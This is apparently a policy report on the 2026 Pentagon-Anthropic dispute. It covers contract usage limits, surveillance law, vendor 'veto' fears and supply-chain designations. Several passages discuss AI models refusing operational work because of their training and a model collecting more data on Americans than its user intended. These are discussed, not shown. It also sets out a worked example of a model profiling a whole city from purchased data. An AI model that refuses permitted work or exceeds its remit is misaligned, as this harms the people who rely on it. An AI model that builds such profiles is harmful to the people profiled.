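Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth on July 6 that the Pentagon had given no details of the contracts beyond the "lawful operational use" standard, despite earlier requests. She requested the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether their terms were identical and whether any company had received language that the Pentagon had not offered Anthropic in February (Warren, 2026). The last question matters because if OpenAI obtained a ban on monitoring Americans with purchased data while Anthropic was told to permit it, the Pentagon was not applying one standard to everyone. In October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the new deals "appear to" give the Pentagon more control over how it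 uses the models. That caution is reasonable, since outsiders have read so little of the contracts.

### Whether restating the law restrains anything

Most of the published limits forbid things that the law or the Pentagon's own policy already forbids, but OpenAI thinks they are still worth having. The company says that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and that the contract explicitly excludes it from lawful use. A breach would also give OpenAI grounds to terminate the contract. These terms are a real gain because a company can point to a promise the government made to it, while a citizen who suspects unlawful surveillance may struggle to prove that it affected them, which courts usually require before hearing a case.

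OpenAI also says its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so its systems must keep to current standards even if the government later loosens them. This would be a valuable protection, because the government writes some of the rules that apply to it. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, March 2, 2026) discusses this claim.

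The published excerpts give little support to OpenAI's claim that the contract locks in current law and policy. Only one rule has a precise date, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons of January 25, 2023, which appears in a sentence about testing. The sentence on human control refers to whatever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires", without a date. The surveillance statutes have years attached, such as 1978 for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but those are the years in which Congress passed them. Congress has amended that act repeatedly, and a reference to it by name and year would normally include the amendments. Other clauses may do what OpenAI says, but it has not published them.

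Policy is easier to change than statute, and Hegseth's January memorandum set up a way to change it quickly. A "Barrier Removal Board" can waive "non-statutory requirements" that slow the fielding of AI. As worded, that power could extend to an internal directive. If the board waived a policy requirement for human control, a contract that requires such control only where policy does would forbid less, even though its text had not changed.

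Critics think the law itself permits too much. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, shared Amodei's worry about records that agencies buy from brokers. If AI analyses enough of them, he told Fortune, the government may "in effect" be conducting mass surveillance that no law prohibits. Warren likewise wrote that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. For both of them, a promise to obey the law gives no protection where it is most needed. The Decoder said of OpenAI's deal that "all lawful use" leaves "plenty of wiggle room".

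One way to test a contractual limit is to look for something that it forbids and the law allows. OpenAI's original excerpts contain almost nothing of this kind. The March 2 addition passes this test because it prohibits buying Americans' data and using it to track them, which can be legal. So the critics were right about the first version, and their criticism seems to have improved it. The weapons language did not change in the same way. OpenAI's protection there comes from its control of the cloud service and its own staff, and Google reportedly agreed to give up part of the equivalent control.

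### The same phrase in civilian contracts

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for much of the federal government. On March 6, 2026, a week after the president told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the GSA released a draft clause for its AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft would have given the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free" licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract, as quoted by the law firm Venable (2026). It would also have let agencies connect the system to other government systems for any such purpose.

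The draft's irrevocable licence went further than OpenAI's published terms with the Pentagon, which OpenAI says it can terminate if the government breaks the agreement. A developer that had granted an irrevocable licence would find it much harder to withdraw, even if it believed an agency was using its model illegally. The draft was also meant for ordinary civilian purchases, where the government can hardly argue that a limit on use might get soldiers killed.

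ARI's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) expressed "grave concerns" and singled out the irrevocable licence. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Response to Proposed GSAR Clause* (2026) warned that the draft as a whole could limit competition and raise the government's costs. Many firms that sell AI to agencies build their products on another company's model and cannot grant rights they do not have. The clause would have forced them to renegotiate with the developer or leave the market.

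The GSA's June redraft dropped the broad licence and limited the government's use to the purposes and scope of work in each contract or order, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Contractors would keep ownership of their models and would not have to disclose the weights. In August, PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence but asked for other changes.

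If a licence is tied to a stated purpose, the developer can see what the agency wants to do before signing. It can decline a contract to analyse Americans' travel records and still accept one to summarise planning applications. If the agency later wants to use the model for something else, it has to ask again. This is slower for the agency, and a military with urgent and secret needs has a better case than a civilian office for avoiding this kind of licence.

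According to Covington, the GSA announced the final clause on September 28, and it took effect on October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists many changes from the June draft, but not a return to the "any lawful" licence. The government kept the right to suspend use of a model at any time and to run automated tests for bias, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Contractors must report any material change that substantially weakens a model's safety guardrails or performance within seven days. A developer that trained its model to refuse more requests would have to report this only if the refusals counted as worse performance, so the rule only partly addresses the government's fear of undisclosed guardrails.

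According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (Wiley Rein, 2026), the final clause also overrides any conflicting usage policy or terms of service. How much control developers lose will depend on the work each contract describes. A developer's ban on surveillance does not conflict with a contract for translation, but it might conflict with a contract for monitoring travellers, in which case the developer would have to object before signing.

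Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that companies that had commented on the drafts were partly relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. The GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its usual regulations that works as policy until the agency withdraws it or makes it permanent. Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts. The GSA still plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment, but had set no date by early October.

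## What US law allows in surveillance of Americans

If a contract allows every lawful use, its limits on surveillance are only as strict as the law. The government generally needs a court's approval to tap an American's phone or to make a phone company hand over a record of someone's movements. But the rules are much looser for records the government can buy, which were the ones Amodei was worried about.

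Most of these rules control how the government gets information. They do much less to limit how it uses information it already has, which is where AI makes the most difference.

### Private records in other people's hands

The Fourth Amendment applies when the government carries out a "search", which usually means intruding on something a person can reasonably expect to keep private. The police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. A judge issues one only if there is probable cause to expect such evidence, and the warrant must describe what the police will search.

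In the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that this protection did not cover a customer's bank records or the phone numbers a person had dialled. It reasoned that people who give information to a company take the risk that the company will pass it on. This reasoning is known as the third-party doctrine. Smartphones constantly send information to companies, so the doctrine would leave their owners little privacy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court refused to apply the doctrine to seven days of location records from a phone company.

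The latest case is the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a 2019 robbery in Virginia had used a warrant to make Google identify phones that were near the scene. Google's records showed a phone's position roughly every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. The government argued that obtaining only two hours of this data did not count as a search, and that users had chosen to share it with Google. The court rejected both arguments on June 29. It reasoned that even a brief record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

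In both cases, however, the government had forced a company to hand over the data. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* points out that neither ruling settles whether the government needs a warrant to buy the same data from a broker. Agencies say it does not. Tokson's *Government Purchases of Private Data* (2024) found that most of the government bodies that had considered the question saw buying as a valid way around the warrant rule, although some disagreed. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026) reports that the courts have still not squarely decided the question.

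The agencies' position looks weaker after *Chatrie*. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) argues that if people keep a privacy interest in data that Google holds, it makes little sense for that interest to disappear because the government paid for the data. The argument is persuasive for location data, which brokers often get from apps whose users don't know that anyone is selling it. But Laperruque and Ringrose don't expect the courts to settle the matter soon. Agencies buy data in secret, so few people know that they have a purchase to challenge, and *Chatrie* took seven years.

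### The rules for intelligence agencies

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 governs much of the intelligence surveillance inside the United States. To monitor someone's communications under Title I, the government must generally convince a special court that there is probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent.

Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, is looser and lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate court order for each target, provided the targets are abroad. The court approves the general procedures once a year. If an American writes to a target, the agencies collect that message too, and they can later search the stored messages for an American's communications without a warrant. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives an official estimate of 349,823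 targets in 2025. The FBI reported 7,413 searches for Americans' data that year, down from 119,383 in 2022.

Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, the day after the House failed to extend it, but collection has continued. The court had approved another year of collection in March, and existing approvals remain valid until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that the March approval expires on March 17, 2027. If Congress does nothing, the government will then generally need an individual order for each target, which would narrow what a licence for "all lawful uses" covers.

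FISA mainly covers intercepting communications and ordering companies to help, so it puts few limits on agencies buying databases from brokers.

The main rules for purchased data come from the executive branch. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, lets intelligence agencies collect several kinds of information about Americans, including publicly available information. The Pentagon's manual for applying the order, DoD Manual 5240.01, counts information as publicly available if the public can buy it. A database of people's movements can therefore qualify if it is for sale to the public, even though the people in it never published anything.

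The manual requires staff to have an authorised intelligence mission and bars them from collecting information about Americans solely to monitor protests or other activity that the First Amendment protects. But an intelligence mission can be broad. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* warns that the way the Trump administration has designated foreign groups as terrorist organisations could allow investigations of Americans with even a remote connection to those groups.

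A 2024 policy for all US intelligence agencies adds safeguards for "sensitive" commercial data, such as written approval and restricted access. Each agency decides which datasets are sensitive and which safeguards they need, and location data does not automatically count as sensitive. Memoranda from the U.S. Air Force (2025) and the U.S. Space Force (2026) apply these ideas to their own intelligence staff. Both call commercial data a "fundamentally essential source of information" and warn that it can expose Americans' private details. The military relies largely on its own staff to manage this risk.

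The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 is the main law that keeps the military out of police work, but lawyers disagree about how far it restricts intelligence gathering. During the Vietnam War, the Army used some 1,500 agents to watch civil rights and anti-war groups and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. Some of those affected sued, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) that they could not bring the case because they had not shown that the programme's existence had harmed them.

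### What a model adds

The military was buying data on a large scale long before it had Claude. Bang and Gallagher explain in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance* that brokers get much of this data from advertising marketplaces. U.S. Special Operations Command bought location data taken from apps including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grew by more than 100 billion records a day. The Pentagon has acknowledged that it buys commercial data but has not disclosed how much.

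It also had software for combining these records, but older tools mostly matched datasets through a shared identifier, such as a name or phone number, and people had to sort the information into categories first. A language model can work directly from messy text such as posts, transcripts and reports. In studies cited by Just Security, models matched anonymous accounts to their owners' LinkedIn profiles and inferred people's political views from writing that did not mention politics. An analyst could ask a model which people in a dataset were likely to attend a certain protest.

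The difference is partly one of effort. When profiling a person took an analyst several days, an agency had to choose whom to profile, and this protected most people even where the law did not. David Bader, a computing professor, says in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) that building profiles of millions of Americans "used to be computationally impractical". Amodei made a similar argument to Michael in their emails. He also said that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user meant it to, even if nobody had bad intentions.

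The profiles can also be wrong. One study of five models found that they overestimated their chances of being right by 20% to 60%. A mistaken inference could put someone on a watchlist, and that person might never learn why.

### One request under three standards

Suppose the Pentagon buys two databases covering a city of 500,000 people. One shows where each phone has been, the other shows which websites its owner visited, and both identify the phone only by an advertising number. An intelligence analyst asks a model to profile every resident, including their home, workplace, religion and likely politics. The model treats each phone's overnight location as its owner's home, finds a name for that address in property records, and summarises where the person goes and what they read. The analyst gets these profiles without anyone tapping a phone or applying to a court.

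Under current law, the Pentagon could not easily compel disclosure of this data, since no judge should find probable cause to search a whole city's records, but the agencies believe it could buy the data without a warrant. A resident who learned of the purchase could make a good argument from *Chatrie* about the location records. The argument about browsing records is less certain because the court has not ruled on them, but they are also very revealing, and people rarely mean to share them with the government.

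The rest depends largely on the analyst's purpose. If the analyst wants to find agents of a foreign government, the Pentagon's lawyers could plausibly approve the request, with whatever safeguards the agency thinks the data needs. If the analyst only wants to find likely protesters, the Pentagon's manual forbids it. Using soldiers to round up those people would also face restrictions under the Posse Comitatus Act. But the model could produce the same profiles in each case, and those profiles would still exist if a later official had a different purpose.

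Anthropic's red line would rule out the request whatever its purpose, because it is plainly mass surveillance of Americans. A smaller request is harder to judge. The analyst might start with one suspected foreign agent and ask which phones were often near his. The model would search the whole city's records but might report on only a dozen people. Anthropic would probably allow this, since it says it supports "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions", but it is unclear from the phrase "mass surveillance" how many people are too many. Even a commentator in Lawfare who backed the company's lawsuit wrote that its red lines "need some refinement". The Pentagon had a fair complaint here, since its analysts would need to know the limit before starting work.

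A clause that permits all lawful uses and sets no other limits allows whatever current law allows, so the search for foreign agents could go ahead. The ban on deliberate tracking that OpenAI added to its agreement in March would probably block the full set of profiles.

### Whether the law already forbids it

NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon's Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards* quotes the Pentagon as replying that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance, "which is illegal". The claim of "no interest" may well be sincere, but it describes the intentions of current officials, and a contract can outlast their time in office.

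The second part of the reply is true of some kinds of surveillance. The Pentagon would almost certainly break the law if it secretly recorded millions of Americans' phone calls, or forced Google to hand over location data for a whole city without a warrant. But no federal statute bans "mass surveillance" as such, and the Pentagon does not count its purchases of commercial data as mass domestic surveillance, according to Just Security. The reply is therefore accurate only under the Pentagon's narrow definition.

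Dorf argues in *What the Impasse Between the Defense Department and Anthropic Implies* that the Fourth Amendment may already make mass surveillance unlawful. This could give the Pentagon some support, though Dorf thinks Anthropic had sound reasons to want an explicit term. The Pentagon would struggle to apply the argument to purchased data, because if the Fourth Amendment forbids the bulk profiling of Americans from bought records, some of the military's own purchases are in doubt. Agencies have resisted that conclusion.

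There is a reasonable case for letting the military buy data about Americans. A foreign spy's records are mixed in with everyone else's, so an analyst may have to search many innocent people's records to find them. Advertisers and foreign governments may be able to buy the same databases, so it can seem odd to bar only the military. But the government, unlike an advertiser, can put people on a watchlist or send an officer to their door. The usual safeguard for a power that is both useful and intrusive is outside approval, which the law does not clearly require for purchased data.

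This is why a promise to obey the law did not settle the dispute over the first red line. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, argued in a brief supporting Anthropic that existing law was inadequate for AI surveillance. Rosen agreed in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the law has significant gaps, but doubted that contracts could fill them. She also noted that neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's prohibit mass surveillance of foreigners.

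### Bills that would close the gap

The most direct proposal is the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. It would stop agencies from obtaining location records, the contents of communications and other sensitive data "in exchange for anything of value" (quoted in *End-Running Warrants*). The Pentagon would need a court's approval for much of the data in the example above. The House passed the bill in 2024 with support from both parties, but the Senate did not take it up. A similar bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was still pending in July 2026.

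Other members of Congress want to use the renewal of Section 702 to limit surveillance of Americans. A bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Mike Lee, S. 3893, would renew it but require a warrant to search the collected messages for Americans' communications. The bill would also restrict government purchases from data brokers, according to Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*. A rival House bill, H.R. 8035, would extend Section 702 without changes.

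Supporters of renewing Section 702 hope to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, points out that the incoming Democratic majority would probably insist on reforms. On November 12, more than 25 civil society groups urged Congress not to renew Section 702 through the defence bill and asked it to restrict purchases from data brokers. As of November 18, it was still unsettled whether the bill would include the renewal.

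A ban on buying data would deal with most of the example, but only part of Amodei's argument. The government would still have the data it had lawfully collected by other means, and it could still read public social media posts, from which a model can also infer a person's politics. To cover these sources, Congress would have to regulate the analysis of Americans' data as well as its purchase.

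## Whether usage limits amount to a veto over operations

In his post of February 27, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the US military. Anthropic replied that its limits covered broad areas of use, and Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation. Who was right depends partly on what counts as a veto.

Suppose a commander wants a model to direct interceptors against incoming missiles. If the contract has a fixed ban on fully automated weapons, the planners know about it months ahead and can buy another system. If the supplier can waive the ban on request, its answer decides whether this operation goes ahead with the model. If the supplier cuts off the model while the commander is using it, it stops an operation already under way. A supplier has power over a particular operation when it can grant exceptions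 or withdraw the service, but a fixed limit gives it that power only if the wording is so vague that someone has to ask the supplier what it covers.

The Pentagon used the word more broadly. In a March 5 statement carried by Fortune, it argued that a vendor intrudes on the chain of command when it limits the military's lawful use of an important tool. The Michael memo argued that Anthropic's "unreasonably restrictive terms" would give the company an operational veto. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that backed the government in court, wrote of "a private veto over lawful operations". If every restriction beyond the law is a veto, then Anthropic wanted one, but so does any supplier whose licence forbids a lawful use.

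The D.C. Circuit also took Hegseth's "veto power" remark to be about the contract. In the passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority read it as describing Anthropic's refusal to allow every lawful use. That reading helped the government in court, but it does not support the more alarming idea that Anthropic wanted to judge individual strikes.

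### The meeting of December 4, 2025

Michael asserted in his memo that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operations, but he didn't say when. In a court declaration on March 24, he explained that he meant a negotiating meeting on December 4, 2025. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders told him there that the Pentagon "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception to one of the red lines.

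Michael gave a fuller account in an interview with Pirate Wires (2026). He said he had asked what would happen if hypersonic missiles were on their way and the military had 90 seconds to respond, too little time for a person to do it. By his account, Anthropic's team replied that this might be an exception, "but just call me every time something happens". He said 20 people in the room could confirm it.

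Anthropic denies this. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the company's spokesman called the story "patently false" and said that every version of its proposed contract language would have let its models support missile defence. People familiar with Anthropic's view told Albergotti that the company had offered to write an exception for missile defence into the contract. Amodei repeated to Hegseth on February 24 that Claude could be used to automate missile defence.

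The government's accounts also differ from one another. A defence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) about a similar exchange, but placed it in January and described a single nuclear-armed missile. Michael himself gave another version in remarks quoted by SecurityWeek, in which Anthropic responded to the hypersonic missile scenario with "OK, we'll give you an exception for that" and gave the same answer about a swarm of drones. In this version, he complained that he could not predict every use the military would need over the next 20 years.

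The accounts may all describe the same conversation. Amodei may have suggested a phone call for cases the contract did not cover, while offering to write missile defence into it. If he proposed the call as a permanent arrangement, Michael was right to reject it, because nobody should have to reach a software executive in the 90 seconds before a missile lands. But there is little sign that Anthropic held to the idea. The District Court found no evidence that the company had sought any restriction on operational decisions apart from the usage policy, and noted that the "approval role" in Michael's memo referred to Anthropic's offer to allow exceptions. That offer left Anthropic more open to the charge of seeking a veto than a policy with no exceptions would have.

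Anthropic also told the D.C. Circuit that it had proposed contract language denying itself any right to "control or veto lawful Department of War operational decision-making". Google's classified April agreement reportedly contains almost the same phrase. The Pentagon therefore seems to have accepted a promise from Google much like the one Anthropic had offered, although Google reportedly also agreed to allow any lawful use.

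Michael had a better argument about unforeseen cases. He told Pirate Wires that he could not know "every exception for a three-million-person department", and a Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." The missile and drone examples support this argument. Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons apparently covered even a laser that shoots down drones over a base while people there sleep, though people who worry about such weapons are usually thinking of a machine that decides to kill someone. Anthropic conceded both examples when Michael raised them, which suggests that the ban was broader than the company's reasons for it. A ban limited to weapons that target people would have needed fewer exceptions.

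It is less clear that an unforeseen case would have stopped an operation. Anthropic can't access a model on the Pentagon's classified systems, so Claude would have kept running whether or not anyone called the company. The commander could have used it and left the lawyers to argue about the breach afterwards. The model might still have refused because of its training, or a contractor that had agreed to the usage policy might have hesitated to break it. A promise from Anthropic to answer the phone would not have removed either risk.

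### The question about the Maduro raid

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro in a raid that included air strikes. Palantir, a defence software company whose platform gave the Pentagon access to Claude, was involved. According to Albergotti, an Anthropic employee later asked Palantir about Claude's role. A senior Palantir executive was alarmed by what seemed to be disapproval and told the Pentagon.

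Michael called this the real "trigger point" in the talks. He told Pirate Wires that Anthropic had been trying to get classified information. He also said the company had implied it might withdraw the software, or add a guardrail to prevent an operation, if it disliked how the military had used Claude. Anthropic called this account false. A spokesperson said the company had raised no concerns with its partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

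The court papers do not show what the executive wanted to know. The District Court observed that the question could have been about Claude's ability to do the work, about law or morality, or about something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Before the designations, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use. Michael's memo described it as "clearly permitted" under Anthropic's terms with the contractor, so on the government's account, too, neither red line applied to the operation.

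The D.C. Circuit took the episode more seriously. Its majority wrote that a dispute over whether Anthropic's prohibitions barred the use of Claude in "an ongoing overseas military operation" had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would "perform as needed and intended". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. But the majority noted that news reports in Anthropic's own evidence described the company as raising concerns with Palantir about the Maduro raid.

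The District Court looked for evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model and found only that the company had asked a question, while the D.C. Circuit considered whether the Pentagon had grounds for doubt. The episode is weak evidence of a veto because both Michael's interview and the press reports place the question after the raid, when Claude had already been used. A supplier cannot stop an operation by asking about it afterward, though it can make the customer nervous about the next one.

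The Pentagon had reason to be nervous because it had few alternatives. Albergotti reported that Claude was among the only models available for classified work at the time. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes defence leaders realising how indispensable Anthropic had become and that they might lose access. The same question to Palantir would probably have caused much less alarm if the Pentagon had already had several models on its classified networks.

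The terms may have added to the confusion. Michael told Pirate Wires that the contracts he inherited had 25 pages of restrictions, including one on using Claude to plan strikes with missiles or bombs. Yet he wrote in his memo that the terms clearly permitted Claude's use in the operation. Most likely, different contracts had different terms, or Anthropic had loosened them by then. Either way, an officer or an Anthropic executive could easily have been unsure which rules applied.

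### Google and Project Maven

Other suppliers have done more than ask a question. The best-known case in the United States is Google's departure from Project Maven in 2018. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to develop software that could pick out vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage, because its analysts could not watch the footage fast enough. Google supplied some of the image-recognition technology, which it said was for non-offensive purposes.

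The work became public in March 2018. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the business of war, and some resigned. On June 1, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later, Google published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons.

Google declined future work because of its employees' objections and a new company policy, but it did not switch anything off, and the Pentagon had about nine months' notice. The Pentagon kept Maven going with other contractors, and Palantir became the most important of them. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025 and signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon the following year.

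This was hardly a veto, since Google decided what it would sell and the military carried on without it. The Pentagon still lost time and the help of some very good engineers when Google left. It also learned that a supplier's staff could get the company to change its decision after the work had begun, which no contract clause about permitted uses would have prevented.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, is the strongest evidence for the Pentagon's fear. Soon after Russia's invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's forces came to depend on it to communicate between units and fly drones. SpaceX controls where the service works, so it can turn it on or off in an area without touching the terminals on the ground.

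The most famous incident, which is often misreported, took place in September 2022, when explosive Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection on their way to the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Elon Musk said that Starlink coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to activate it because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation of the war. He was responding to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of him, which said that he had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast. Isaacson then corrected his account and said that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed the service reached Crimea.

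On the corrected account, SpaceX refused an exception to an existing geographic limit rather than withdrawing service in the middle of the attack. The result was much the same for the people running the operation, because they did not know about the limit and asked for the exception when the drones needed it. Musk therefore decided whether this attack could use Starlink, based on his view of how Russia would respond. This is very close to the arrangement that Michael says Anthropic proposed.

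Reuters reported a more serious case in July 2025. According to three people familiar with the order, Musk told SpaceX in late September 2022 to cut coverage in areas that included part of the Kherson region, where Ukraine was advancing. At least 100 terminals lost service. Ukrainian troops lost communications without warning, drones stopped sending pictures, and an attempt to surround a Russian position failed, although Ukraine later retook the area. One of the three linked the order to Musk's fear of Russian nuclear retaliation. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate. If Reuters is right, a supplier stopped part of an offensive that was already under way.

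SpaceX also tightened its limits during the war. In February 2023, its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to restrict Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones, because it had never intended the service for offensive purposes. The company was entitled to that view, but Ukraine's forces had already built their tactics around the service.

Ukraine kept using Starlink because nothing else offered comparable coverage. The Pentagon responded by buying Starlink service for Ukraine, which it announced in June 2023. Before that, Ukraine had relied on donations, foreign funding and private payments, which gave it little say over the terms. A formal contract can set out where the service must work and who may change that, but SpaceX would still have the technical ability to turn off a region.

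### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft handled a restriction differently in 2025. On August 6, the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing a vast collection of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud, much of it in a data centre in the Netherlands. Microsoft, whose terms of service prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, ordered an outside review.

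On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. He said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report. He added that Microsoft had relied on its own business records, such as those showing how much storage the ministry used, and had not read the ministry's data. Microsoft continued other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

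Microsoft told the ministry about its decision before Smith announced it, but the unit had much longer to prepare because the press investigation had already made a restriction likely. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Israeli officials said the military's capabilities had not suffered.

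Microsoft withdrew a working service from a military customer, and the customer had no say in it. But Microsoft was enforcing an existing rule after a several-week review, and it cut only the services connected with the breach. It did not have to judge whether a particular strike was wise. The case also shows how little a supplier may know about a customer's activities. Microsoft hosted the system on its own cloud but acted only after journalists had described it. A similar investigation of Claude Gov would be harder, and Anthropic would have no service to disable.

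### The Nimbus contract

Israel had tried to rule out such a suspension in another contract. Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion agreement from 2021, Google and Amazon supply cloud services to Israeli government bodies, including the military. The Guardian and its partners reported in October 2025, citing leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, that the companies may not suspend or restrict Israel's access, even if they conclude that Israel has broken their terms of service. A company that did so would face financial penalties and legal action.

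The reported reason was much like Michael's. Israeli officials thought employees, shareholders or activists might press the companies to cut Israel off, as Google's staff had pressed Google to drop Maven, and wanted to make sure the companies couldn't give in. Microsoft had bid for the contract and lost, and the Guardian's sources said its bid suffered partly because it would not accept some of Israel's demands.

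Google has said that Israeli ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. That can be true even if, as reported, the contract bars Google from cutting off their service. A customer can promise to follow a rule even when the supplier has given up its main way of enforcing it. The supplier can still complain or refuse to renew, but the customer keeps the service in the meantime.

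No supplier has publicly tested the clause by suspending Nimbus, so it is hard to know how well it would work. Google and Amazon still run the computers and could physically turn the service off, although the contract makes that expensive. The contract also can't guarantee that the companies would defy a court or a sanctions law in their own countries. Israel benefits because a company under pressure from its staff would have to weigh that pressure against a large penalty.

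However, the clause protects unlawful or abusive uses as well as legitimate ones. If the leaked Nimbus terms are accurate, Microsoft's response to the surveillance reports would have breached them. The "irrevocable" licence in the GSA's March draft would have raised a similar problem in American civilian contracts, although the draft limited the government to lawful purposes.

### When the fear is well founded

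A government has good reason to fear a veto when a supplier can interrupt a service that forces are using and the forces have no quick replacement. Starlink met both conditions in 2022. Microsoft could also interrupt its service, but the Israeli unit could move its data elsewhere. Google's exit from Maven left the Pentagon nine months to find other contractors. The supplier's motives matter less, because losing the service causes forces the same trouble whatever the supplier's reason.

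The fear is also reasonable when the supplier decides case by case. A fixed rule can be too strict, but planners can read it and prepare. When Musk had to decide about Crimea, Ukraine could not have predicted his answer from the terms of service. An exception granted by phone has the same weakness, even if the person answering usually agrees, because the operation depends on someone outside the chain of command being available and willing.

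Anthropic's written limits were mostly predictable. The Pentagon had known about both red lines from the start, and Amodei said he knew of no operation they had obstructed. Anthropic had no switch like SpaceX's. When the relationship broke down on the eve of the war with Iran, the government ordered Claude's removal, while Amodei said he wanted to make sure troops would not be "deprived of important tools in the middle of major combat operations". The company had legal and commercial reasons to say so, but it was still offering to continue service during operations.

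Hegseth's charge was therefore mostly wrong about Anthropic's contract, though the Pentagon had grounds for concern about its dependence. It had let one model become hard to replace, under terms that were unclear in places, and some of its access ran through contractors with their own commitments. Clearer drafting could have dealt with much of this. The contract could have listed missile defence and similar uses as permitted, and let the commander act on a reasonable reading of any doubtful term and settle the dispute afterwards. It could also have required Anthropic and the contractors hosting Claude to give several months' notice before ending the service, unless the law required them to stop sooner. Anthropic could have kept both red lines under such terms, and the Pentagon would not have needed to call anyone during an attack.

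## Excluding a supplier as a security risk

If the Pentagon could not accept Anthropic's terms, it could buy from someone else. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". According to a commentary in Lawfare, the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor."

If the Pentagon had let its agreement with Anthropic lapse, a contractor could still have used Claude to write software for the Pentagon, unless its own contract forbade it. A supply chain risk designation also restricts what other suppliers may use in their work for the Pentagon, and it publicly marks the designated company as a danger to national security.

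The government ordinarily excludes contractors through debarment, which it uses mostly against companies that have committed fraud or performed badly. Officials generally have to tell the company why they want to exclude it and let it respond. Congress has also passed two laws for excluding suppliers that threaten government computer systems, and Hegseth used both against Anthropic on March 3.

### What the two statutes require

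Section 3252 began as part of the defence act for 2011. According to Lawfare, Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service got into the Pentagon's classified networks with malware on a USB drive. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Section 4713 dates from 2018, and the head of any agency it covers can use it.

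| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
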